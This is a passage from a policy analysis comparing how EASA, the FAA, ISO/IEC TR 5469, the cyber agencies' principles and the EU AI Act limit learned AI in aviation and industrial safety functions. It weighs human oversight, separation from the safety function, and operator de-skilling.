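EASA started on that later stage with Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 operations, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The previous issue, from March 2024, covered only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. That issue already listed people's limited understanding of a model's behaviour among the main challenges.

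For Level 3, the new paper describes two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system imitates a watchful human. According to mefby, EASA intends both forms to meet the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. But delegated oversight stretches the meaning of "human". It is more like the monitor in a Simplex design, and its value would likewise depend on things such as separate sensors and enough time for the backup to act. Remote oversight needs a person who is ready to take over after long periods with little to do.

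The paper also proposes letting some systems meet a lower assurance level if they make flying safer overall. Developers have traditionally received no credit for accidents that a system prevents. Under the proposal, an EASA board could lower the required level by one grade, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set floor. The case for this is fair, because a demanding grade could keep a useful warning system out of the cockpit. But the benefit will mostly come from ordinary flights, while the assurance level is meant to prevent rare failures. A developer would have to show that the benefits outweigh the harm from those failures, with much less evidence about the failures than the benefits.

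The concept paper is not binding, but manufacturers can already seek approval. EASA can impose a special condition, an extra requirement for a design feature that existing rules don't cover. It issued one for machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, in April 2022. EASA confirms in its AI roadmap that certification projects already apply its earlier concept papers in this way.

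The first approvals are likely to be for modest functions. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected systems that warn of a runway overrun to be approved first, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Both alert the pilots and leave the response to them.

### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI may support analysis and improve efficiency, but that people must remain the only decision-makers. The ECA opposes giving AI "operational authority, even limited" in safety-critical work at the current stage of the technology. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach their outputs, and wants AI to meet the same certification standards as other aircraft systems.

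EASA aims to control the risk in stages. It told Halldale that the framework lets low-risk uses advance faster and applies stronger oversight to the most critical ones. The limits on criticality and on learning in operation are meant to keep early uses manageable for regulators and industry.

The two sides therefore disagree most about Level 2. EASA would allow a learned system to select and carry out some actions while a person supervises, but the association would allow it only to advise.

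Pilots already accept automation with operational authority, since an autopilot moves the controls without the pilot approving each movement. The association's objection is therefore strongest against systems that nobody can fully explain. Its demand for equal certification standards supports this reading, but if a learned component met those standards, the association would need another reason to keep denying it the authority an autopilot has.

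The association still has good reason to doubt that supervision makes Level 2 safe. A person can override the AI only after noticing the mistake, and the crews in the MCAS accidents had little time to do so. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues also found that people had more trouble returning to manual control when the automation had chosen actions than when it had only supplied information.

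Limiting AI to advice leaves pilots with formal authority over every decision, but they may catch fewer of its mistakes after years of good advice. Suppose a system gives bad advice once in 1,000 times and pilots catch nine of every ten mistakes. They would follow bad advice once in 10,000 times. If they came to catch only half the mistakes, they would follow bad advice once in 2,000 times.

EASA appears to recognise this problem. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, it warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Waller's slides on the agency's plans, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also list the risk of de-skilling among the matters that developers should assess.

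The dispute may take years to affect many cockpits. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. AI is improving so fast that the technology may well be ready sooner, but approval also depends on how quickly anyone can produce the evidence for it.

### The joint standard and the American position

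The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are writing a joint standard that should fill in some of the missing methods. Called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, it sets out a process for developing and certifying safety-related aviation products that use AI. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites a draft that was open for consultation in 2025, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026 as the target for the finished standard. Regulators would still have to decide whether following it is an acceptable way to comply with their rules.

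The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been less specific than EASA. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and planned work, but no approval criteria. The roadmap distinguishes AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn, and favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. For now, applicants have to show that a learned component meets the existing airworthiness rules, including those on the severity and probability of failures. They have more freedom to propose their own methods than under EASA's specifications, but they know less in advance about what the FAA will accept.

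### AI inside and outside an industrial safety function

For industrial plants, the main question is whether the AI is part of the safety function. IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, barely covers AI. The software part of the 2010 edition lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels (SIL) 2 to 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. This is weaker than a ban, because a developer can still justify the choice. It also applies only to fault correction, so it doesn't settle whether a neural network may control a valve.

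ISO and IEC addressed the wider question in their 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It groups uses of AI by how they relate to the safety function:

- At level A, the AI is part of the safety system. It may make the system's decisions (A1) or only support them, for example by diagnosing faults (A2).
- At level B, engineers use AI while developing the safety system, but it does not run in the finished product.
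- At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- At level D, the AI is outside the safety function and separate enough not to affect it.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No adequate methods are known for Class III, so there is little basis for using such technology in a safety function.

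A learned controller with a conventional trip can therefore be acceptable even if nobody can fully verify the model, because the safety case depends mainly on the trip. The report also describes ways to combine AI with simpler functions that supervise it or take over from it, much as a Simplex design does.

Even when a learned controller shares no hardware with the safety system, level C is a better choice than level D until records show that the controller does not place more demands on the trip. In the earlier tank calculation, a learned controller that caused five times as many upsets raised the accident rate fivefold, although the trip was completely separate.

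The technical report contains guidance but no requirements, so a company cannot comply with it as it can with IEC 61511. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, which was still in draft in 2025 and has parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification is a step below a full international standard, but this one would give assessors requirements to check against.

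### The cyber agencies' principles

In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber agencies and their partners published principles for owners of critical infrastructure. The four principles are to understand AI, consider whether to use it in the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. Owners should therefore have a reason to prefer AI over established automation before they work out how to control it.

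The agencies' warning that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions does not rule out other learned components, such as a small model that predicts a pump failure or a reinforcement-learning controller that sets valves within fixed limits. This distinction is reasonable because engineers can define and test a valve controller's few outputs much more easily than a language model's free text. But a narrow model can still fail in unfamiliar conditions, so the warning's limited scope should not reassure owners who use one.

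The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety and prefer to have them in the loop. They advise keeping a way to return to manual operation, but they also warn that operators may lose their skills. The advice and the warning are hard to reconcile in a plant like Yokkaichi, where a reliable learned controller leaves operators little practice.

The principles are voluntary and let each owner decide details such as the maximum time for a takeover and the interval between practice sessions. An owner that adopts all four would still need to hold drills and record the results to know whether the night shift can run the unit without AI.

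### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, although its most relevant duties take effect in stages. The text, available from the Swiss legal site datenrecht, sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain products that need an outside safety assessment.

Under the Act, a component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. A learned overpressure trip clearly qualifies. A learned controller that runs the process is harder to classify. Its failure could endanger people, which suggests that it qualifies, but the Act's recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as devices that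 monitor water pressure. On that description, a learned controller that a gas network needs for normal operation might not be subject to the high-risk duties, although its mistakes could be just as dangerous as a safety component's failure.

High-risk systems must allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing them must be able to understand the systems' limits, watch for overreliance on them, disregard their output and stop them safely. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A stop button on a learned controller is useful only if something else can then run or shut down the plant. If the learned component is itself a safety trip, stopping it could remove the protection, so designers need a safe state that does not depend on the AI.

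The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As originally passed, it applied the high-risk duties to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 and to safety components of products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Negotiators had a draft agreement on the amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by 8 May 2026. Owners therefore need to check the amended Act before relying on the original dates.

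Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 brings the Act's requirements into aviation law through EASA's rules. This is one reason EASA published NPA 2025-07.

### How the limits compare

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Main limit on AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Severity of failure and level of authority | Engineers may underestimate the severity |
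| EASA's Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | More assurance for more critical uses | Few agreed methods for producing the evidence |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Separation from the safety function, or suitable methods inside it | AI outside the safety function can still raise the risk |
| Cyber agencies' principles | Voluntary guidance | Human responsibility and a way to revert | No measure of whether people can take over |
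| EU AI Act | Law, with phased duties | Human oversight of high-risk uses | Unclear treatment of ordinary controllers |

The IMO's code for autonomous ships, which is voluntary for now, relies on the authority of a responsible human master and the automatic protection of fallback states.

These differences could determine whether a company may use a controller. Suppose a learned model controls the pressure in a gas plant. An independent relief valve and a conventional trip protect the equipment, and an operator can switch to manual control. Under the ISO and IEC approach, the owner has a good case for using the model if the protection is adequate for the number of upsets it causes. Under the cyber agencies' principles, the owner should also explain why the model needs direct control and show that staff can manage without it. A rule modelled on a strict reading of EASA's severity limit could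 exclude the model, because a pressure failure might kill people if the protection did not work.

Aviation has reasons to be stricter than the gas industry. An aircraft has to keep flying, while a gas plant can usually shut down. An aircraft's backup may also need the same information as the system that failed, whereas a plant's relief valve works regardless of why the pressure rose. A single rule for both sectors would probably be too strict for gas plants or too lenient for aircraft.

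The industrial approach also gives owners more reason to invest in protection, because installing a good separate trip can make a learned controller easier to approve. A flat severity limit lacks that incentive, but it is much harder to evade with an optimistic claim that safeguards are independent. British fuel companies made several such claims in their overfill studies, about equipment far simpler than a neural network.
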